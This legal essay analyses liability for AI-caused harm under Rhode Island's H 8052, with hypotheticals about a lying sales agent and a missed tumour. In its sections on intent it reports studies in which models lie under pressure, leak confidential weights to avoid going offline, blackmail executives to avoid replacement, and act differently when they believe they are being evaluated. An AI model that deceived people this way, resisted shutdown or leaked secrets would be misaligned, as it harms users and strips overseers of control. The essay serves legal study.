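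Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that even a careless developer is generally not liable in negligence when its model defrauds a stranger. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and with narrow exceptions nobody has a duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, and New York's highest court held that their negligence gave the lender no claim. The careless developer is in the same legal position as those accountants. Ramakrishnan also imagines a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. The trader owes nothing to a listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice, and current negligence law treats a model that commits fraud the same way as the parrot.

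### A dishonest errand

Suppose a woman in Providence wants to get rid of an old piano. She asks an AI agent to find someone to take it by Friday and tells it that the soundboard is cracked. The agent tells a music teacher that the piano is free and in good playing order. The teacher pays movers $600, discovers the crack and pays another $200 to dispose of the piano.

Under H 8052, the teacher must first show that the agent's conduct caused her loss, which is easy because she hired the movers in reliance on its message. She must then show that the same conduct would be wrongful if a person did it. A person who knew about the crack and wrote that the piano played well would have committed fraud. The bill lets the court presume that the agent had the same state of mind as that person.

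The teacher must also show that neither the user nor any intermediary intended the lie or caused it through negligence. The bill defines intermediaries as those who fine-tuned, modified or "scaffolded" the system. Scaffolding means building software around a model so that it can carry out tasks. The owner told the agent the truth and had no reason to expect it to lie. If the company that built the agent on top of the model was careful too, the model's developer owes the teacher $800, even if it can prove that it followed every accepted safety practice.

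The teacher could prove most of this with the agent's messages and the owner's instructions, without seeing the developer's training records. Under current law, she would struggle to recover the money from anyone. The bill does not define "injury", so the developer might object that losing $800 is not one. But the bill expressly excludes defamation, which would be unnecessary if the bill covered only physical harm.

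The result is stranger if the company that built the agent carelessly skipped routine tests that would have exposed the agent's tendency to lie. The lie then results from an intermediary's negligence, so the developer is not liable under the bill. The teacher could sue the company, but she would face the rule against recovering purely financial loss. Her legal position would have been better if everyone had been careful. A court could avoid this result by reading "negligence" in the bill to mean the complete tort, including a duty to the victim. The company's carelessness would then not protect the developer if the company owed the teacher no duty.

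Proof raises a similar problem. To win against the company, the teacher must prove that it was careless, and to win against the developer, she must prove that the company was careful. If the evidence about the company's testing is evenly balanced, she can prove neither and could lose both claims, even though either the company or the developer ought to pay.

### What the defences add

H 8052 gives developers two defences, both of which the developer must establish. The standard-of-care defence applies if the system met the standard "applicable to humans who perform the same function". The capability-failure defence applies if the system merely fell short of what the user intended or reasonably expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a person. An agent that books the second-cheapest flight instead of the cheapest has probably failed only in this way.

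Neither defence adds much to a negligence claim under the bill. The victim must already prove that a person who acted as the system did would have been negligent, which includes proving that the conduct fell below the standard of care. Once she has done so, the developer can hardly prove that the same conduct met the standard, and it needs no defence if she fails. The wording of the standard-of-care defence makes clear that the court should compare a system reading X-rays with a radiologist rather than with any sane adult, but ordinary negligence law would probably lead to the same comparison, because it judges people who do skilled work by the standards of that work.

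The standard-of-care defence could matter more for intentional torts that do not depend on carelessness. A person who sells someone else's goods, reasonably believing he owns them, commits the tort of conversion and owes the owner the value of the goods. Suppose an AI agent clearing a warehouse makes the same reasonable mistake. The owner can show that a human would have committed a tort, but the developer can reply that a careful warehouse manager would have made the same mistake. The defence might then excuse the developer where a person would have had to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of comparing the AI's conduct to a person's.

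Both defences have their greatest effect outside the claim that H 8052 creates, because each is an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". A developer could use them against a victim who sues on other grounds, such as the developer's own carelessness.

### A tumour that doctors would also have missed

Suppose a hospital reasonably relies on an AI tool to read routine chest X-rays. The tool reports that a patient's X-ray is clear, but a small tumour lies partly behind her collarbone. Doctors discover it a year later, after it has spread. At the trial, the experts agree that a competent radiologist would also have missed it.

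The patient's claim under H 8052 fails because a radiologist who read the X-ray the same way would not have been negligent. This result is defensible because she would have had no claim against a human radiologist either.

Now suppose the developer knew from its own tests that the tool often missed tumours behind bones. The developer had finished an update that fixed the problem, but held it back for the next paid version and did not warn the hospital. Under current law, the patient could sue the developer for negligence. She could also argue that the developer should have warned the hospital, or that the tool's design was defective, using the update as evidence that a safer design was available. She would have a serious case, but she might not win, partly because no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, according to Ramakrishnan.

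Under H 8052, the developer would only have to prove that the tool read the X-ray as well as a competent radiologist. That proof would defeat the patient's claim under the bill and all her other claims against the developer, so she would be worse off than without the bill. She could still sue the hospital, but it had no reason to doubt the tool.

A system can behave carefully even when its developer did not. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because the developer connected it to an unreliable database. The chatbot may have relied on the database reasonably, even though the developer was careless in supplying it. He therefore argues that liability for a model's "negligence" cannot replace liability for the developer's own. H 8052 would make that substitution whenever a developer could establish either defence.

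The outcome changes if the tumour was obvious. Suppose any competent radiologist would have seen it, but the tool makes fewer mistakes than radiologists do across thousands of X-rays. Some scholars would judge an AI system by its overall error rate, which would give the developer a defence. The bill refers to the function the system was performing when it allegedly caused the injury, which suggests that the court should judge the tool's reading of that X-ray. A good record does not excuse a radiologist who carelessly misses an obvious tumour, so on this interpretation it would not protect the developer, who would have to pay.

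Other proposals would treat the patient with the hidden tumour differently. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would make manufacturers and deployers bear the cost of all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, including medical AI, regardless of fault. The patient would receive compensation even though no doctor would have found the tumour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would not help her, because its thresholds for harm to people are 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries. But it expressly preserves negligence and product liability claims, so she would keep the ones she already has.

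### The 2025 bills and New York's version

The absolute defences were new in 2026. Carson's earlier bill, H 5224, and its Senate counterpart, S 358, covered fewer systems but did not affect existing claims. Senator Victoria Gu said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that the proposal "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". The table compares the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), which is the text of H 5224, with the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and H 8052.

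| | Rhode Island H 5224 (2025) | New York A 8833 (2025) | Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million; large fine-tuned versions; copies | Models trained above the same thresholds | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People who were not users | People who were not users | Anyone injured |
| When a user or intermediary shields the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The same | They intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
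| Claims the defences defeat | Strict liability claims | Strict liability claims | Any claim against the developer |

In the hidden tumour case, the patient would lose her strict liability claim under all three texts, but under the 2025 texts she could still sue over the developer's failure to release the update or warn the hospital.

The music teacher's position is less clear because both 2025 texts cover only injuries that satisfy "the actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim", and a developer could argue that her purely financial loss does not count. H 8052 drops that phrase. It also improves the rule about users by releasing the developer only if the user was actually at fault. The 2025 wording might release the developer merely because the user could anticipate that something might go wrong, and even a careful user often could, since reports of misbehaving AI agents are now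 common.

The redrafting also mistakenly left the defences in H 8052 referring to a "covered model", a term that the 2026 text no longer defines. A court would probably apply the defences to any AI system, but a victim could argue that they apply only to the large models that the 2025 bill covered, or to none.

None of these bills has left committee. The House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). S 358 was also held for further study on 18 March and died on 20 June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). The House committee held the new bill, H 8052, for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no Senate companion bill. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A 8833 on 9 June 2025.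 Its last recorded step is a referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

### TechNet's objections

In a letter of 1 April 2026, TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, urged the House committee not to advance H 8052. It rejected the presumption about mental states and also raised objections about strict liability, the effect on open-source models, the human standard of care and causation.

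#### Strict liability

TechNet calls the bill's strict liability "unprecedented" and considers it suitable for inherently dangerous activities but not for general-purpose technology. Weil disputes the distinction because he sees frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Liability under H 8052 requires wrongful conduct by the system, so the bill does not depend on Weil's view, and it resembles an employer's liability for its staff more than an owner's liability for a tiger. Rose (2026), a Rhode Island resident who supported the bill, also made the comparison with employers.

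TechNet is right that Rhode Island would stand out among American states. Two other bills on developers' liability, the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) and the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), build on product liability instead. So does the European Union, whose member states must extend their product liability rules to software by 9 December 2026, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*.

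Developers that had to pay for injuries regardless of the care they took would still have an incentive to invest in safety, contrary to another of TechNet's arguments. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $3 million worth of injuries. A developer that has to pay for the injuries saves $2 million by running the test, even if no other company runs it. Under negligence law, the developer may avoid paying for either the test or the injuries if a court would not consider the test a normal precaution.

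The academic literature contains better arguments against strict liability. Ramakrishnan worries that developers would withhold useful capabilities, because they would pay for the harm their models cause without capturing all the benefits to society. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than it improved their safety. Weil responds to the general worry about innovation by arguing that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes.

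Others object to applying one rule to every kind of AI. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, points out that an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. H 8052 partly answers this objection, since a treadmill that simply stops working has done nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), would use negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the application and the type of harm.

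Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law but extend it, giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did it. A jury could infer from the agent's behaviour alone that its developer had been careless. In the piano case, the teacher could get the case to a jury with little more than the agent's messages, but the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan and Weil therefore disagree mainly over who bears the $800 loss when the developer was careful. Weil's answer seems fairer to the teacher, who never chose to use an AI system and had no way to demand a safer one.

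TechNet's own proposal includes a defence of reasonable care. Adopting this defence would mean giving up Weil's main aim, but it would still help some victims if the developer had to prove that it took reasonable care.

#### Open-source release

The objection about open-source models is stronger. Suppose a researcher publishes a model, and a company she has never heard of adapts and deploys it carefully. If the model injures someone, she could be liable even though she had no control over how the company used it, because the bill protects her only if a user or intermediary was at fault. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) similarly objected that developers often cannot see how deployers use their models.

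The 2026 text made this problem worse by removing the size threshold, so someone who fine-tunes a small model at home now counts as a developer. PRA Group, which buys consumer debt, asked the legislature in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) to limit the bill to high-risk applications such as frontier models. TechNet (2025) had called the earlier $100 million threshold arbitrary and predicted that it would soon be out of date. A threshold that a regulator could update would address both complaints better than having none.

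As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's model bill limits strict liability for open releases to reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, and it exempts accredited universities.

#### The human standard of care

TechNet argues that no established human standard exists for a model that can do many things. The bill largely avoids this problem by comparing the system with humans who perform the function that led to the injury. The same model would be compared with a radiologist when it reads an X-ray, and with a person running an errand when it gives away a piano.

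An AI system's conduct is hard to compare with a person's when no human does the same job. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant, with no obvious human counterpart, that runs a house and malfunctions, causing the house to burn down. The lack of a counterpart could hurt the homeowner more than the developer, because the homeowner would first have to prove that a person in the assistant's place would have been negligent.

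Even in a familiar profession, competent practice may stop being a useful standard. Ramakrishnan observes that if nearly all competent doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs amounts to comparing the model with itself. The model could then repeat a serious mistake across the profession and still meet the standard.

TechNet also predicts disputes over the line between a capability failure and wrongful conduct. Those disputes would arise even without the defence, because the victim already has to prove that the conduct would be wrongful if a person did it.

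#### Causation

TechNet's last objection is that an AI system's output depends on its training data, design, fine-tuning and instructions, which makes it very hard to trace an injury to a particular development decision. H 8052 does not require the victim to do this. The music teacher has to connect her loss to the agent's message, but not to the training decision that made the agent likely to lie. This difficulty is greater under negligence law, which TechNet prefers, because the victim must identify a careless decision and prove that a better one would have prevented her injury.

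Causation would be harder to prove where a human checked the system's work. Suppose the X-ray tool missed an obvious tumour and a radiologist then approved its report without looking closely. Her carelessness did not cause the tool's mistake, so H 8052 would not automatically release the developer from liability. But the developer could argue that the radiologist's failure to check caused the patient's injury, and the bill leaves that argument to the ordinary rules on causation.

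## Intent: how the law supplies a state of mind

A driver who runs over a pedestrian may have committed murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending on what the driver knew and wanted, even though the collision could look the same in each case. When a human-equivalence clause borrows an offence of this kind, the court must imagine a person in the system's place and decide what that person knew and wanted. The verdict depends on that decision. In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Albert and Brown (2024) imagine an attack drone that kills the wrong target and call it "nonsensical" to ask whether this is murder or manslaughter. In their view, machines can commit only strict-liability wrongs.

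O'Keefe and colleagues note that under the Model Penal Code, purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on the defendant's own aims, beliefs or awareness of risk. Even negligence often depends partly on what the defendant knew. Yet common-law countries have often left intent undefined and relied on jurors to recognise it, according to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). That paper uses the legal philosopher Duff's account, in which a person intends a result if she wants it, believes her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

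### Two words about a car

Suppose a used-car dealer has an AI agent that answers buyers' messages, with instructions to sell as many cars as possible. A woman asks whether a hatchback has been in an accident. The agent replies "No accidents", and she pays $9,000. The car had been in a serious collision, so it was worth only $6,000. No employee saw the exchange.

Whether a human salesman committed fraud by writing those two words would depend on his state of mind. He did if he had just read the repair report, but not if he had opened another hatchback's file by mistake and believed what he wrote, although the buyer might have a different claim, such as breach of contract. If he had checked nothing and written what buyers like to hear, courts would generally treat that as fraud too, because he knew he had no basis for a statement he presented as fact.

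The agent's records could show that it retrieved the repair report, the wrong file or nothing. To focus on the mental element, we assume that any liability would fall on the dealer under every approach below, and that the dealer tested and supervised the agent with reasonable care.

When an AI system carries out the act, there may be nobody who has the state of mind that the offence requires under existing law. *AI and the Law* (Law Commission of England and Wales, 2025) gives an example under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to induce certain investments by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and no human checks them. The system learns that false claims persuade more investors. The company does not know about the false statements. It is reckless only if it is aware of the risk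 and unreasonably takes it, which is hard to prove if the risk seemed remote. The court looks for knowledge in the company and its people, so what the system has learned does not count.

### Dropping the mental element

The simplest solution is to make the dealer liable for any false statement that causes a payment. The dealer then owes the buyer $3,000 regardless of which file the agent opened. The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends its model bill on catastrophic harm partly by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is held inside a few developers' laboratories.

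A milder example comes from securities law. In December 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which lapsed with that Congress. Ayres and Balkin report that the bill would have removed the need to prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, for some violations involving AI. But it would have excused anyone who had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them, so the careful dealer would not be liable under a rule like this.

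If the law drops the mental element, a court need not examine software's state of mind, but the law no longer compares the software with a human. The salesman who opened the wrong file did not commit fraud, yet the dealer would be liable if its AI agent made the same mistake. That may be a reasonable way to allocate the loss, but calling it fraud is misleading, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such conduct a separate name. They also point out that a developer can often ignore the mental element when designing an agent. An agent that never makes false statements while trying to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so deliberately, whatever its state of mind.

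### Judging the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to the people behind the AI system. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human wrongdoer, Ayres and Balkin would hold these people to a standard of reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin start from the reason the law has mental elements, which is that punishing every harmful mistake would lead people to avoid a good deal of innocent and useful activity. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning when it required prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding that the statements were threatening. The same concern explains why public figures must prove "actual malice" in defamation cases. Ayres and Balkin reply that current AI programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into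 silence. This is convincing for the software, but the people who pay for its mistakes can still be deterred. The car dealer might stop its agent from answering any questions about accidents, even those it would have answered truthfully. Requiring only reasonable care reduces this danger.

On the assumed facts, the dealer was careful, so it owes nothing even if the agent had read the repair report. If the dealer had ignored complaints from earlier buyers, it would probably owe $3,000, as long as acting on them would have prevented the false answer. The buyer's claim therefore depends on the dealer's internal practices, which she may know nothing about.

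Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law should, "where necessary", presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They do not specify when this is necessary, and the presumption would establish only part of the state of mind that fraud requires. It is foreseeable that a buyer who reads "No accidents" will be more willing to pay, so a court could presume that the agent intended this effect. But fraud also requires knowing that the statement is false, or at least being reckless about whether it is true, which a presumption about consequences does not establish.

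Other proposals attribute intent to the developer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses oblique intent, which covers results that a person foresees as practically certain but does not aim for. A developer who knows that its sales agent will almost certainly deceive some buyers might have oblique intent, even if the developer would prefer honest sales. The paper argues that the European Union's AI Act goes further by treating a developer as intending any foreseeable outcome, reasoning it calls "circular". The criticism is fair, because foreseeability is ordinarily part of the test for negligence. Treating it as intent removes the distinction between a developer who wanted buyers to be deceived and one who carelessly failed to prevent it.

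### Inferring the state of mind from conduct

Rhode Island's H 8052 keeps the mental element but makes it easier to prove. The injured person must first persuade the judge or jury that a natural person who acted similarly in similar circumstances would probably have had the required state of mind. The court then presumes that the AI system had it too. To rebut the presumption, the developer must persuade the judge or jury that the system did not have that state of mind, so the presumption stands if the evidence is evenly balanced.

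The bill also provides that "it shall not be a defense" that AI systems cannot have mental states. The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 bill contained the same rule. Weil explains that many people doubt whether AI systems have mental states. The presumption lets a court infer the mental state it would infer in a human, without deciding whether AI systems can have one.

If this rule applied to the dealer, the buyer would win where the agent had read the repair report, because a salesman who had read it would have been lying. She would probably lose where the agent had opened the wrong file, because a salesman might honestly have believed what the file said. The presumption would help her where the agent had checked nothing, because a salesman would have known he was guessing.

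The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 bill creates liability for conduct that would be a tort or a crime, but its presumption about state of mind applies only to torts. This looks like a drafting mistake. If a claim rested on a crime with no corresponding tort, the injured person would have to prove the system's state of mind without the presumption, though the developer still could not argue that software has no mental states. The car buyer would not be affected, because fraud is also a tort.

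Companies can also argue the opposite, that the software has a mind of its own and they are not responsible for what it does. Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after it gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* recounts. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, though defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability likewise rules out the defence that a model "seemed to have intent".

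Under the Rhode Island rule, a developer must show that its system lacked the relevant state of mind on a particular occasion, and cannot simply argue that software always lacks it. For example, the developer could show that the repair report never reached the model. But if the report did reach the model, the court needs some idea of what it would mean for software to know or intend something, and the bill defines neither.

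### Looking for functional evidence

One answer is to define mental states by what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to take actions that further an end and avoid actions that frustrate it. A system could have such a disposition without any feelings or experiences. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest rules for courts, such as treating a system as knowing any information it received while carrying out the task. Courts could also consider the system's instructions, how its developer trained it and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Eventually they might use interpretability research, in which researchers try to relate a model's internal calculations to concepts people understand.

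In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang look for evidence of human fault instead. They accept that software cannot have a guilty mind, but argue that its design can reveal the priorities of the people who built and deployed it. They use three kinds of evidence:

- The system's goals serve as evidence of intent. A court can find them in the training data or in the reward function, which scores the behaviour that training encourages.
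- Its ability to predict outcomes serves as evidence of foresight. If its logs contain warnings about a harm, the developer cannot easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable.
- Its safety features show whether the people responsible took proper care.

The details of the goal affect how serious the fault is. A reward for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might instead indicate recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content.

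In the car case, the buyer's lawyer might find that the agent's training rewarded only completed sales. The agent's log might also show that, just before answering, it wrote that mentioning the collision would probably lose the sale. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' approach, this would be good evidence that the agent knew about the collision and concealed it to make the sale. Mukherjee and Chang would also examine who chose the reward and ignored the risk. That might be the developer, in which case the dealer could escape liability.

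Functional evidence probably shows most accurately what happened, but it is expensive. The dealer and the developer hold most of the records, and an expert to interpret them could easily cost more than the $3,000 at stake. Rhode Island's presumption avoids much of this cost by letting the buyer start from the conversation and its circumstances.

A general measure of how purposeful a system is would not fill this gap. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose deciding how much oversight a system needs by scoring it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores. They estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant would score about 3.0, enough to justify requiring a lawyer's approval for important clauses. They say the test still needs validation and warn that systems might behave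 differently under evaluation. A high score would show that the car dealer's agent could pursue a goal, but not whether it knew about this collision.

The table compares the results for the careful dealer.

| Approach | Agent read the repair report | Agent read the wrong file | Agent checked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the mental element | Owes $3,000 | Owes $3,000 | Owes $3,000 |
| Judge the people by their care | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
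| Infer intent from conduct | Owes $3,000 unless it rebuts the presumption | Probably owes nothing | Owes $3,000 unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Look for functional evidence in the agent | Owes $3,000 if the records link the lie to the sales goal | Owes nothing | Probably owes nothing without evidence that the agent was bluffing |

### Why a model's act may reveal less than a person's

Jurors can infer a salesman's intent from his conduct because they know a lot about people. They know that a salesman who reads a report about a serious collision will usually remember it a minute later, that he understands buyers care about collisions, and that he may earn a commission. If he then writes "No accidents", deliberate deception is by far the most likely explanation.

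A language model may produce the same sentence for other reasons. The repair report may have been in the text the model received but had little effect on its answer, or the model may have written "No accidents" because the phrase is common in advertisements for used cars. The human comparison is especially unreliable when the model has no information about the car's history. A person who invents that history normally knows he is inventing it, but a model can produce an invented detail, often called a hallucination, without any sign that it has distinguished the detail from a fact. Under Rhode Island's presumption, a court could therefore mistake an ordinary hallucination for a bluff.

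Jurors' intuitions may add to the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the law professor Erin Sheley's objection that people's intuitions about inferring mental states from conduct are unreliable for non-human entities such as corporations. Psychologists have also found that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. A jury that hears how an AI agent cost someone her savings may be too quick to conclude that the agent intended the loss.

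### What experiments on models add

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to distinguish lies from mistakes in language models. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. The researchers first ask a model factual questions without pressuring it to lie, and treat its answers as its beliefs if they are consistent. They then put the model in a situation that encourages a false statement and compare what it says with those beliefs. They count the model as dishonest if it changes a correct answer under pressure, and as inaccurate if it was wrong both times.

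*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure, and reports that even leading models readily lie in these tests. In one type, which closely resembles the car case, the model privately receives particular facts along with instructions that encourage it to give the user a false account. These results weaken the claim that a model's false statements are always errors. But where the instructions encourage deception, the obvious person to suspect of a guilty mind is whoever wrote them. The car dealer's agent had only been told to sell cars, so evidence of its own aims would matter more.

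*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026) includes a scenario in which the model's goal is to avoid going offline for ten minutes. It can choose a harmless action or send the company's confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an unauthorised outsider. The model chose the harmful option in 24 of 30 runs, and its subsequent action matched its choice every time. Across ten versions of the prompt, the average probability of the harmful answer was 0.84. These figures come from a single illustrative scenario, so they do not show how often models behave this way in general.

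The consistency suggests the choice was not a random slip, but does not establish what a court would call intent. The prompt explicitly permitted both actions. An employee whose instructions allowed him to send confidential files would have a different state of mind from one who stole them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what counts as "scheming" by an AI system. Some include harmful acts the model was told to perform, while others include only those it adopts without direct instruction. The paper recommends varying how direct, conflicting or ambiguous the instructions are before concluding what caused the behaviour.

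Courts could use a similar method with an AI agent, though not with a human defendant, whose decision can't be rerun under different conditions. If the model and its records still exist, an expert can replay the conversation hundreds of times, replacing the repair report with a clean one or removing the instruction to sell. If the agent usually disclosed the collision without a sales target but concealed it with one, this would be strong evidence that it was acting on what it knew in order to sell the car. If it wrote "No accidents" just as often whatever the report said, the developer would have a good case for rebutting the presumption.

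Replays have limits. If the agent conceals the collision in only 15 out of 100 runs, the developer might argue that the lie was a rare accident, but a salesman who deceives one customer in seven has still deceived that customer. A test may also fail to reproduce the conditions the agent originally faced. The Law Commission describes experiments in which models managed tasks for a fictional company and learned that it planned to replace them or change its objectives. Some blackmailed executives or leaked secrets, even when instructed not to, and some behaved worse when told that the situation was real. A model that behaves well in an expert's replay may therefore have behaved differently with a customer.

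A model's written reasoning is also better evidence of bad intent than of innocence. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and O'Keefe and colleagues compare these to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. But they cite research showing that the steps do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they advise caution before treating the absence of incriminating reasoning as evidence of innocence. If the agent wrote that it should hide the collision, the buyer has strong evidence, but the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence for the dealer.

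None of this proves that models have minds in the ordinary sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if a model's words can refer to things in the world, this would not show that the model itself acts intentionally. It also finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. But a court deciding who should pay for the car can do without such proof and examine whether the agent had the relevant information and whether its answer depended on the goal of making a sale. Current methods can sometimes answer both questions, though not easily or with certainty.

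### TechNet's objection and the example of corporations

In its letter on H 8052, TechNet argues that the presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes" AI systems. It writes that these systems produce outputs from statistical patterns in their training data and have no intent, knowledge or purpose. It considers the presumption an unworkable fiction that would make intentional torts much easier to prove, and wants the committee to remove it.

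A model that uses statistical patterns can still choose its answers according to what will produce a sale, so TechNet's description of how models work does not settle the legal question. *Governing AI Agents* argues that AI agents can no longer be accurately described as machines that simply respond to their programming, because they can deceive people and strategically withhold information. TechNet's objection is stronger when the agent had no relevant information, since the presumption may then treat a hallucination as a lie. The legislature could meet that objection with a narrower rule, such as one that presumes knowledge only if the system had received the relevant information.

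Supporters of the presumption can also point out that the law already attributes intent to entities without minds. In 1909, the US Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of the New York Central railroad for its employees' conduct. Critics had objected that a corporation "has no soul" and so could not have a wicked intent. Rillotta and Robbins, who are former federal prosecutors, suggest in *The People vs. ChatGPT?* (2023) that courts might extend this reasoning to an AI program that defrauds customers on a company's behalf. They also warn that broad criminal statutes are usually a poor way to advance new legal theories.

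The precedent is of limited help because a human employee usually had the intent that the law attributes to the corporation. In the car case, there may be no such person. American courts have sometimes attributed to a corporation knowledge that no single employee had. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge, but each piece of that knowledge still belonged to a human being.

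A closer rule, from a 1952 New Jersey decision that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, charges a corporation with notice of what its own records contain. Under that rule, a court could treat the car dealer as having notice of the repair report without deciding anything about the agent's mind. But such notice is usually not the actual knowledge that fraud requires. The corporate cases show that attributing a state of mind to an artificial entity is not absurd, but they do not establish that a court should do so when no human had any part of that state of mind.

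### Compensation and punishment

Attributing intent to an AI system is easiest to defend when the result is compensation. The buyer has lost $3,000, and either she or the dealer must bear the loss. The dealer chose to use the agent and profited from the sale, while the buyer had no control over the agent. A court can reasonably make the dealer pay without finding that anyone there lied, just as it can make an employer pay for an employee's fraud.

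Courts may award punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing such as fraud, and liability insurance often excludes harm that the insured intended. H 8052 does not specify whether a system's presumed intent could support punitive damages against its developer or defeat the developer's insurance cover. Neither result would make much sense if the developer had been careful. Losing cover could also hurt the victim, since a small developer might be unable to pay without it.

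Criminal punishment is harder to justify because it condemns the defendant. A presumption like Rhode Island's would probably also be unconstitutional in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not give instructions that might lead a jury to presume intent from the defendant's actions. It applied the same principle to rebuttable presumptions in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), because the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature could create an offence with no mental element, but the objection about honest mistakes would be strongest if that offence were used to impose serious punishment on a careful dealer.

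If the law cannot attribute a crime to the company, prosecutors may focus on the person closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, as *Operational Agency* recounts. They charged the distracted safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang worry that such outcomes blame the nearest person regardless of how much control that person had.

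Prosecutors do not need to attribute a state of mind to software when the people behind it have guilty minds. If the car dealer's manager reads several complaints about concealed collisions and leaves the agent running because sales are good, a court can judge him by what he knew and chose to do.

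## Defamation: false statements no person chose to make

Defamation is the only tort that Rhode Island's H 8052 expressly leaves out. It is a false statement to a third party that damages someone's reputation. A language model can produce such a statement without anyone at the company choosing or seeing the words. But a claim usually depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, and the US Constitution limits a legislature's power to drop that requirement.

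Suppose a woman runs a small day-care centre in Tucson. A father asks an AI search tool about her, and it answers that the state suspended her licence in 2022 because she left a child in a locked car. The answer links to two news articles, neither of which mentions her. He sends his daughter elsewhere, and the centre loses $12,000 in fees. On 1 March the owner writes to the company that runs the tool, enclosing proof that the state has never suspended her licence. In April the tool gives another family the same answer in slightly different words, and she loses another $12,000. Every answer carries a warning that AI can make mistakes.

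### What the owner must prove

To win, the owner generally has to prove that the company published a false statement of fact about her, that it was at fault, and that the statement harmed her. Whether the words state a fact about her depends on how a reasonable reader would understand them, so a court need not decide whether the software meant anything by them. "The state suspended her licence in 2022" is a factual claim that anyone can check. The company's best reply is that readers know that AI makes errors and would not take the answer as fact.

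In defamation law, publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. OpenAI argued in a motion that ChatGPT's output is not publication, but a Georgia judge denied the motion without giving reasons, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Evidence is a harder problem because chatbot conversations are private, so people often learn of a false accusation only by luck. If the owner had typed the question herself, the answer would have reached nobody else. She can prove both publication and harm because two families told her why they left.

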